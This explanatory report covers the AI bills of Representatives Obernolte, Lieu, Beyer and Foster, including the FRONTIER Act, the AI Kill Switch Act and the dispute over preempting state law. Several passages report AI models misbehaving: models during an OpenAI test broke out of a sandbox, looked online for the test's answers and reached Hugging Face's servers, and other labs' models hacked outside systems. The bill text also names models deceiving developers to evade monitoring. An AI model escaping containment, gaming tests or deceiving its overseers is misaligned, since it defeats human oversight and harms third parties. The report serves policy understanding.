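# Members of Congress with technical training who lead on AI: Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Bill Foster

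## The four members, their training and the House AI Task Force

Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Bill Foster are members of the US House of Representatives with technical training who lead much of the chamber's work on artificial intelligence (AI). Obernolte is a Republican and the other three are Democrats. Obernolte has worked on national rules for the most advanced AI models, Lieu on a way to shut down dangerous systems, Beyer on protecting state AI laws and Foster on tracking exported AI chips. All four served on the House AI Task Force, a bipartisan group of 24 members that reported on AI policy in December 2024. Obernolte and Lieu, who led the task force, gathered many of its recommendations into one bill in April 2026. Nearly all of this work involves a dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

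### The members

Obernolte represents California's 23rd district, east of Los Angeles. He is the only one of the four with a completed degree in AI, a master's he earned at UCLA in the 1990s after a bachelor's in engineering and applied science at the California Institute of Technology. His doctorate is in public administration. Before politics he founded and ran a video game studio. He sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the law on commercial technology, and on the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, where he chairs the subcommittee on research and technology.

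Lieu represents California's 36th district, along the coast and west side of Los Angeles County. He has bachelor's degrees in computer science and political science from Stanford University and a law degree from Georgetown University, and he served as a lawyer in the Air Force. He sits on the Judiciary Committee and is vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, a party leadership position.

Beyer, who represents Virginia's 8th district just outside Washington, has an economics degree from Williams College and was a car dealer and Virginia's lieutenant governor before he came to Congress. In 2022, in his seventies, he began taking classes at George Mason University, aiming for a master's degree in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He had to start with undergraduate mathematics and programming. He has coursework from George Mason rather than a degree, so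 it is not a credential equivalent to Obernolte's master's. He sits on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, and in the last Congress he was a vice chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, an informal group of members interested in AI.

Foster, who represents Illinois's 11th district west of Chicago, has the longest research career of the four but no degree in computing. He earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard University with a thesis on whether protons decay, then spent more than twenty years at Fermilab, the national particle physics laboratory in Illinois. There he worked on particle accelerators and on the experiment that found the top quark, and he designed computer chips. His chip design experience is more relevant to his AI work than his doctorate is, because his main AI bill concerns hardware. He sits on the Financial Services Committee and chaired its own task force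 on AI when Democrats last held the House.

### How a bill moves through the House

Any member can introduce a bill. The Speaker then refers it to the committee or committees that cover its subject. Most bills stop there, because a committee's chair decides which ones get attention. A bill the chair favors may get a hearing with witnesses and then a markup, the meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. A committee that approves a bill "orders it reported."

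A bill approved in committee may not get a floor vote, because the majority party's leaders control the schedule. They usually bring up uncontroversial bills under a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. They bring up contested bills under terms set by the Rules Committee, and those bills need only a simple majority. The Senate must then pass the same text, and the President must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto.

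All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. The present one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, even if it has passed the House, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### Preemption, the 2025 moratorium and the executive order

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal statutes supreme over state ones. Congress can write into a law that no state may enforce a certain kind of rule, and courts can also find that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one. Preemption can be partial. A federal law can set a minimum standard and leave states free to be stricter, or it can set a maximum that no state may exceed. For AI, preemption would bar states from making or enforcing some of their own rules.

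The matter is urgent because states have acted on AI and Congress mostly has not. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* reports that the White House and some members of Congress want to limit state action to protect innovation and gain time for a national rule. State leaders respond that they had to act because Congress did not.

In 2025, House Republicans made the first serious attempt to hold back state AI laws by putting a ten-year ban on enforcing them into that year's large budget bill. The House passed the bill in May by 215 votes to 214, with Obernolte in favor and Lieu, Beyer and Foster against. Those votes are weak evidence of the four members' views on AI, since the bill also covered taxes, health care and immigration. Senate supporters changed the ban into a condition on federal money, partly to satisfy the rule that everything in a budget bill must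 really concern the budget. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Opposition to a federal ban came from both parties. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* lists the conservative Republicans Chip Roy and Thomas Massie and the liberal Democrats Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren among the opponents. More than 280 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter against a ban, and 36 state attorneys general made similar appeals. Republican leaders revived the idea late in 2025, but it failed again.

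President Trump then turned to an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," which he signed in December 2025. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. It is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and it carries only the powers that the Constitution or an act of Congress has already given him. He cannot create a new federal rule on AI by signing a paper, so there is nothing for state laws to conflict with. What he can do is tell federal agencies to use the tools they have, and the order does that in several ways:

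- A litigation task force is to sue states over their AI laws, on the ground that the laws conflict with existing federal law or unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Secretary of Commerce reviews state laws and sends the task force its targets.
- The Secretary may withhold money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, which pays for internet infrastructure.
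- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state requirements. The Federal Trade Commission must explain how existing consumer protection law applies to AI models.
- Presidential advisers are to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI rules. The draft must leave alone state laws on child safety, on data center infrastructure and on a state's own use of AI, among other areas.

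The last item is close to an admission that lasting preemption needs Congress. The other items are legally uncertain. David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, has pointed to the federal power over interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of the nonprofit Public Knowledge replied that states regulate such commerce "all the time," and cited a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court let California restrict the sale of pork from other states. The communications commission's part faces a separate problem. An agency's rule can override state law only where Congress has given the agency authority over the subject, and Congress wrote this commission's powers for telephone and broadcast companies. A state law therefore stays in force under the order until a court blocks it. But a state that keeps its law risks a lawsuit and the loss of broadband money, so a legislature might well back down before any judge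 has ruled. Critics have called the order a moratorium for that reason.

### The House AI Task Force

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the House AI Task Force in February 2024 with twelve members from each party. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists Obernolte as chair, Lieu as co-chair, and Beyer and Foster among the Democrats. The members came from 20 House committees and heard from more than 100 experts in industry, universities, government and civil society.

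Their report, published in December 2024, contained 66 key findings and 89 recommendations across 14 areas, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It generally took a sector-by-sector approach, in which agencies that already oversee a field, such as medicine or banking, would use their existing expertise and legal powers to handle the AI in that field, and Congress would fill any gaps it found. This makes sense for a program that reads X-rays, where the danger is a missed tumor and the Food and Drug Administration already knows how to judge medical devices. The case is weaker for a general-purpose model that can write software, advise on chemistry and act on its own across the internet, because no sector's regulator is responsible for it. Obernolte and Lieu each later tried to deal with such models directly in legislation on advanced AI.

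The report carefully avoided taking a side on preemption. It described preemption as a tool that Congress could use, noted that it can set a floor or a ceiling, warned of complicated legal questions and recommended a study of the AI rules that already apply in different sectors. Twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats could all sign this, but it gave Congress no answer when the moratorium came up five months later.

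### The American Leadership in AI Act

Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, on April 27, 2026. Its six titles combine more than 20 existing bipartisan proposals, many of which act on the task force's recommendations.

The part on standards and testing relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST would identify and promote best practices for the transparency, safety, security and performance of AI systems, and the government would take a larger role in the international bodies that set technical standards. Buyers and regulators would have better ways to measure AI, but the standards are voluntary, so developers would not have to submit their systems for measurement.

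The research title would widen access to shared computing and other research resources, and would set up prize competitions for ambitious AI projects. Training a large model takes more computing power than most universities can afford, so the CREATE AI Act would establish a permanent National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing time, data and tools open to researchers outside the big companies. The House Science Committee approved a first version of the bill, from 2023, in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it in 2025 as H.R. 2385, which LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists among the bills related to the new package.

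The bill would update the rules for how federal agencies buy and run AI systems, encourage agencies to manage risk consistently and improve the tracking of security flaws in AI. Nextgov highlights a provision on accountability for systems whose flawed or biased decisions affect individuals. Government use is the area where Congress has the most control over AI without regulating industry, because agencies must follow the purchasing rules it sets.

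Two other parts would apply to private conduct. One would protect whistleblowers who report AI safety risks or violations of law. This matters more in AI than in many industries because only the people building an advanced model can see much of what outsiders would want to know about it. Ordinary whistleblower law may also give little protection to an employee who sees a danger that no statute yet forbids. The other part would give victims of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, stronger legal remedies and raise penalties for fraud and impersonation carried out with AI. The package also has smaller items, such as grants for AI education and a tax deduction for employers who give their workers cybersecurity training.

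According to a CNBC report carried on Lieu's website, *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), H.R. 8516 avoids two of the harder questions: whether a federal standard should preempt state AI laws, and whether AI systems used in places like critical infrastructure and education should have to pass tests. "It is not designed to be controversial," Lieu told CNBC, adding that he wanted to get something done this term. Obernolte backed the bill while working on an AI package of his own. Because the bill doesn't address preemption, he and Lieu could agree on all of it and still disagree on that question.

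The Speaker referred the bill to seven committees, with Science in the lead, on the day it was introduced. LegiScan showed no further action as of September 2026, even though the bill avoids controversy. Obernolte was the only Republican among its five sponsors, and neither Beyer nor Foster sponsored it.

The package's breadth is probably part of the trouble, since it covers science, commerce, agriculture, government operations, education, criminal law and taxes, which gives seven committee chairs a say. Narrower bills have done better. On June 25, 2026, a committee voted 29 to 0 to report H.R. 2385. On the same day, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the Science Committee approved an Obernolte bill to write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. Another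 bill on LegiScan's related list, H.R. 3679, had reached the Senate by February. Much of the package could become law through separate bills even if the package itself never gets a vote.

### After the November 2026 election

Time is short for all of these bills. Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026 (St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, 2026), and by late November they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). H.R. 8516 will lapse unless both chambers pass it in the few weeks before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

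Obernolte nearly lost his race, which was the last in California that the Associated Press called, on November 16. Miller (2026), in *5 races that changed the face of California’s congressional delegation*, describes the result as unexpectedly close. He returns as one of four Republicans among the state's 52 House members, and his party will be in the minority. The majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee, so he will lose his subcommittee chairmanship and can no longer schedule hearings on his own bills. He will need Democratic partners to pass anything.

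Lieu gains the most. He kept his seat, as the Daily Bruin's *Incumbent Ted Lieu keeps 36th district House of Representatives seat* (2026) reported on election night, and two weeks later House Democrats chose him to chair their caucus. He takes over in January and will be the first Asian American in the post, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026). Deseret News' *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority* (2026) lists him in a leadership group with Jeffries, the party's nominee for Speaker. Lieu will not set the floor schedule as caucus chair, but he will work with the people who do.

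Foster defeated a Republican challenger, Jeff Walter (Lissau, 2026, *Foster shakes off challenge by Elburn’s Walter to retain 11th Congressional seat*). Beyer declared victory at an election night rally in Alexandria (Leayman, 2026, *Warner, Beyer claim reelection wins at Alexandria election night rally*). Both men will move from the minority to the majority, so their own party's chairs will decide whether their bills get a markup.

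The Science Committee chair may be the most important one for the task force's agenda. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said the day after the election that she would seek the post (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). AI will be only one of the demands on her time. *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee* (Daniel, 2026) reports that the committee's Democrats want above all to undo the administration's damage to science while still pursuing bipartisan work. Lofgren said the committee has "a lot to cover" (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, 2026).

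A Democratic Congress will not settle the preemption fight alone. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow. President Trump can veto any standard that lacks the preemption he has asked for. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. In the House, that is 290 if every member votes, so even with 258 seats Democrats would need about 32 Republicans.

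## Jay Obernolte's bills for a national framework on advanced AI

Obernolte wants Congress to write one set of safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and to stop states from writing their own. He has proposed this in two texts, both with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Great American AI Act, released on June 4, 2026, is a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing a bill. The FRONTIER Act is a shorter bill they introduced on July 23.

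### The case for one national rulebook

Obernolte and Trahan argued in a joint op-ed, quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, that state laws protect people only in the handful of states that have passed them, and that developers could have to comply with dozens of different legal regimes. They also wanted rules that would outlast a change of party control. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their view that such a policy lasts only "if it's written by both parties."

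For frontier models, the argument about unequal protection is stronger than the one about burden. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names three state laws on frontier safety, from California, New York and Illinois, and describes them as closely related. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI can cope with three similar laws, and the figure of dozens of regimes is a forecast of what other states will do.

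Obernolte has changed which AI risks he emphasizes. In 2023 he told The New York Times that he spent a lot of time explaining to colleagues that AI's chief dangers would not come from evil robots with lasers for eyes. His 2026 legislative texts treat a model that escapes human control as a potential catastrophe, alongside AI help with weapons and cyberattacks. The June draft already included loss of control, so the incidents of July can't explain the change.

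Obernolte's language and remedies got stronger over the summer. In June he spoke of protecting Americans from "emerging risks," as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported. On July 23 he said the new bill would protect them from "catastrophic risk," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Some of the change in wording reflects the second bill's narrower subject. The bill's provisions are better evidence than his wording, because they shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and added a power to halt a model.

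### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to a commentary on the draft by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, moved her to support the bill. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, joined them in releasing the draft. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, but IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that neither has a leadership role there.

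The heaviest duties in the draft fall on "large frontier developers," those with more than $500 million in revenue. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out what they would have to do:

- Write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. It would cover the company's risk thresholds, how it tests against them, how it protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how it decides whether to use or release a model.
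- Hire a licensed outside body, an "independent verification organization," to check that the company follows its framework and that the framework is good enough.
- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI law would be protected from retaliation, with remedies including reinstatement and double back pay.

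CAISI, the federal AI testing center, would gain a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Its AI security standards would stay voluntary, so most of its power over developers would come from licensing the outside auditors, whose licenses it could revoke.

Much of the draft has little to do with frontier safety. It includes AI education grants, higher penalties for AI fraud and a long title on jobs. Employers already have to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the draft would require them to say so and estimate its share of the job losses. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the frontier requirements would not apply to most businesses that only use AI.

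### What the draft would do to two state laws

Section 121 of the draft would preempt any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models," according to Obernolte's summary. The preemption would expire three years after enactment. It would not affect generally applicable laws, common law remedies such as negligence suits, or laws on the use or deployment of AI.

Section 121 would freeze California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models and critical safety incidents. Those duties apply to a company because it trains frontier models, so Section 121 clearly covers them. The federal duties would be similar, with the same $500 million threshold and 15-day deadline, so a California company might notice little difference at first. But the state could not tighten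 its rules for three years. Insurance Journal (2026) gives mandatory testing before release as an example of what the draft would forbid.

Illinois's law on AI in employment, also in force since January 2026, would survive because it regulates how employers use AI, regardless of who trained the model. It bars them from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or firing, and requires them to tell workers when they use it.

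Other laws are harder to classify. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an explanatory document from Trahan's office that listed California's AB 2013 as preempted. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and does not specifically address catastrophes. The draft would replace it with only a pilot program for a documentation template. The document also said Congress would "federalize" the state frontier safety laws, but Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between federalizing a law and preempting it.

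Bullock described the preemption as broad. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to him, argues that he overlooked the word "model." On its reading, building an application on top of a model is AI development but not AI *model* development, so states could still regulate it. That reading of the text is correct, and it matters for the thousands of companies that build such applications. But AB 2013 shows that even under this narrower reading, the preemption covers more than safety law. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where development ends and deployment begins. If a state required chatbots to refuse certain medical questions, the law would regulate use on paper, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply.

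### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, keeps the frontier safety part of the draft and leaves out most of the rest, including the jobs title and the whistleblower protections. It also makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, the regulator. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for Obernolte's separate CAISI bill, H.R. 9363, according to the committee's Republicans. The committee adopted an amendment to that bill from Foster, according to the committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

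The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It sets duties in three tiers, and companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. Its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and count affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
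|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published risk framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization, with reports at least every six months |

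The spending test covers new labs that the draft's $500 million revenue test would have missed. Such a lab can raise billions of dollars and train a dangerous model before it earns much.

The public reports, which the industry calls model cards, would give each model's intended uses, its restrictions, the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

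The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks to limit this. For the very large developers, the licensed organization would also judge whether the precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is odd because a model expected to bring enormous economic gains could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster, and the auditor would have to put a value on both.

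Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the draft. If lives are at imminent risk, they would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if a test was designed to provoke it.

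The biggest addition is an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could ordinarily last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could face ten years in prison.

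Several limits would weaken these provisions. "Catastrophic" means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so harm done to many people one at a time would not qualify. The text sets no direct penalty for a company that rejects its auditor's recommended fixes, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some fixes mandatory. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may soon do what only models trained with more can do today. Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model.

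### What the FRONTIER Act says about state law

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers handle that risk, and reporting of safety incidents. States keep their generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own governments' use of AI.

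This covers fewer subjects than the draft. AB 2013 would probably survive, since its training data summaries don't concern catastrophic risk. So would SB 53's whistleblower protections, which fall outside the three areas. But Section 9 would permanently override SB 53's provisions on the framework, model reports and incident reports, because it has no expiry date. Neither text would override the Illinois employment law.

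The bill doesn't define "new," so California could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new. A court might reject that argument, because Trahan's summary shows that the sponsors intend the bill to apply to SB 53, but the undefined word makes a lawsuit more likely.

The other problem is that Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. California could lose the power to enforce its framework rule months before a federal one applied. Adding a sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin would fix this.

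### The containment proposal and the bill's status

Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on model containment after a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 24 that he was also pressing for a markup in September. The bill requires companies to guard their weights against theft and to report a loss of control afterward, but it has no specific standard for keeping a model confined during testing.

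The September markup does not appear to have happened. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, and no later committee vote has come to light. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that no AI bill cleared by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor. H.R. 9925 will almost certainly lapse when this Congress ends. The Great American AI Act was a draft with no formal status, so it cannot lapse.

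### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Safety groups liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the June draft gave too little in return for preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn today's floor on state AI laws into a ceiling. Trahan replied that the framework "establishes real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems." Both sponsors said they expected to change the draft after hearing from critics.

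They did change it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* gives them credit for that, but it still objects to preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. The whistleblower complaint is mostly fair. The bill would let any member of the public, including employees, confidentially report a safety incident to the Under Secretary. But that channel covers only safety incidents, not violations in general, and the bill wouldn't protect employees who use it from being fired.

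Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats attacked the draft almost at once, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it "a giveaway to the AI industry" at workers' expense. The sponsors could point to the draft's jobs title, but that title mostly provides for collecting data and forecasts, and it offers displaced workers only a study of possible assistance. The second text, the FRONTIER Act, has no jobs title, so it does even less than the draft to answer this objection.

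The sponsors, accused of leaving the states powerless, replied that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. The FRONTIER Act does let them sue, but if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case stops and can resume only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to go easy on a company could therefore file its own suit, settle on lenient terms and perhaps end the state's case as well. Democrats who distrust the current Justice Department have good reason to find the sponsors' reply weak.

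Insurance Journal reported that tech firms praised the draft's limits on state law, but Axios described the White House as skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. Days before the draft came out, President Trump signed an executive order that made federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary. In a July statement to Ripon Advance, Obernolte said his bill concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models and gives them "clear rules of the road."

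The administration has itself sometimes departed from light regulation. In June it effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Companies would get written reasons, a hearing and eventually court review. But Trump would have to sign a bill that regulates the industry and limits his own freedom to restrict a model.

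## Ted Lieu's bill for shutting down dangerous AI systems

No federal law sets out when the government may order a company to shut down a dangerous AI model, and none requires the company to be able to do so. Lieu's main bill of 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would do both. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill is far narrower than Obernolte's bills and has no clause that overrides state AI laws.

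### Lieu's warnings about AI

Lieu has warned about AI since January 2023, when The New York Times ran his op-ed "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out." He liked the technology but feared what it would do without regulation. He doubted that Congress could keep up by passing a law for each use, so he proposed a federal agency for AI and a commission to design it. Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2024) includes the bill to create that commission in a summary of his AI work. He also sponsored a 2023 bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control, but neither bill became law.

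Lieu's 2026 statements are mostly about AI agents, which take actions on their own instead of only answering questions. "I am still freaked out by AI," he said at an event run by The Hill on July 15. According to *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), from Lieu's office, he added that AI had sped up "much more quickly than I thought possible." He could not name any law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed this term.

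In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) used an example to explain the worry about AI agents. If he sends his son to buy a gallon of milk with $4 and it now costs $5, his son will come home without it rather than rob a bank for the other dollar, but an agent fixed on its goal might do something like that. When Lieu used an agent to pitch an article to the Los Angeles Times, he gave it a new email account because he couldn't predict what it would do with his real one.

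Rep. Ted Lieu gave a darker account in a September op-ed, excerpted on his office's *Artificial Intelligence* page. He wrote that companies train models on everything humans have produced, including torture, lying and criminal hacking, and that the models then carry out tasks without moral principles. The milk example fits the evidence better so far, because in the break-in at Hugging Face, the incident he cites most, the models were trying to pass a test.

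### Why he opposes the executive order but works with Obernolte

Lieu accepts that Congress can override state AI laws, but he objects to the December 2025 executive order because President Trump tried to do so alone. The day after Trump signed it, Lieu called it "unconstitutional" and said that only Congress can set a national framework that preempts state laws, according to *Rep Lieu Statement on Trump's Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (2025), from his office. He added that Congress had refused "to preempt states with nothing," that is, without a federal standard to replace their laws. He later co-sponsored Beyer's GUARDRAILS Act, a bill against the order.

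Obernolte also wants Congress to write the rules, so the two can work together, as they did on the House AI Task Force and the American Leadership in AI Act. They disagree about what states may do once a federal standard exists. Lieu wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, while Obernolte's June draft would have barred state laws aimed at model development for three years.

At first Lieu rejected that draft. He leads a party commission on AI with two other Democrats, and the day the draft came out, they said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). By July 15 he was praising Obernolte and Trahan for taking on a difficult subject. He still thought a ceiling "a little dangerous," but said it would need a very strong federal standard that allowed for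 how fast AI changes. In September he called for a committee to take up a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models, almost certainly the FRONTIER Act, but he did not endorse it.

His position had hardened by November 9, when he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In the same interview he asked whether AI companies would rather have the federal government regulate them or "50 states to do it." That's a weak argument for a federal floor, because companies would still have to follow any stricter state law. It works only if the federal standard is strong enough that states see little reason to add to it. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that could try to set such a standard.

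Trahan has moved toward his position. On November 19 she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws with stronger protections and preempt only weaker ones. By the end of the month she had not published bill text to match the summary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face had reported the breach about a week earlier.

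OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. By Lieu's account, the models looked for the test's answers online, got out of the sandbox, took tens of thousands of actions and reached Hugging Face's servers. He also wrote that several agents had messaged each other about weaknesses they had found. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections.

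The incident is strong evidence that a leading company failed to contain its own models, but weaker evidence that models attack people unprompted, because the evaluation told them to pursue "advanced exploitation." The models were wrong about which targets they could attack. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked other companies during tests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites.

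Lieu and Moran also cite the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. On June 12 the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over such models but no legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lieu makes the same complaint, arguing that the department had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

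The two cases cannot have shaped the bill equally. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, a month after the Anthropic order but eight days before OpenAI's announcement. The sponsors had already written the bill when the announcement made it timely.

### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A company would have to meet three conditions to come under it:

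- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers that technology to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill goes further than state safety laws because it includes companies that build systems on other companies' models. She expects the revenue condition to exclude ordinary business users.

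The revenue condition has a flaw, though, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. If "such technology" means one particular model, a company's newest and most capable system would always fall outside the bill. This problem would not arise if the phrase means the company's large AI systems as a group. CISA could settle which meaning applies, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after. CISA could also lower the money thresholds as training gets cheaper, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

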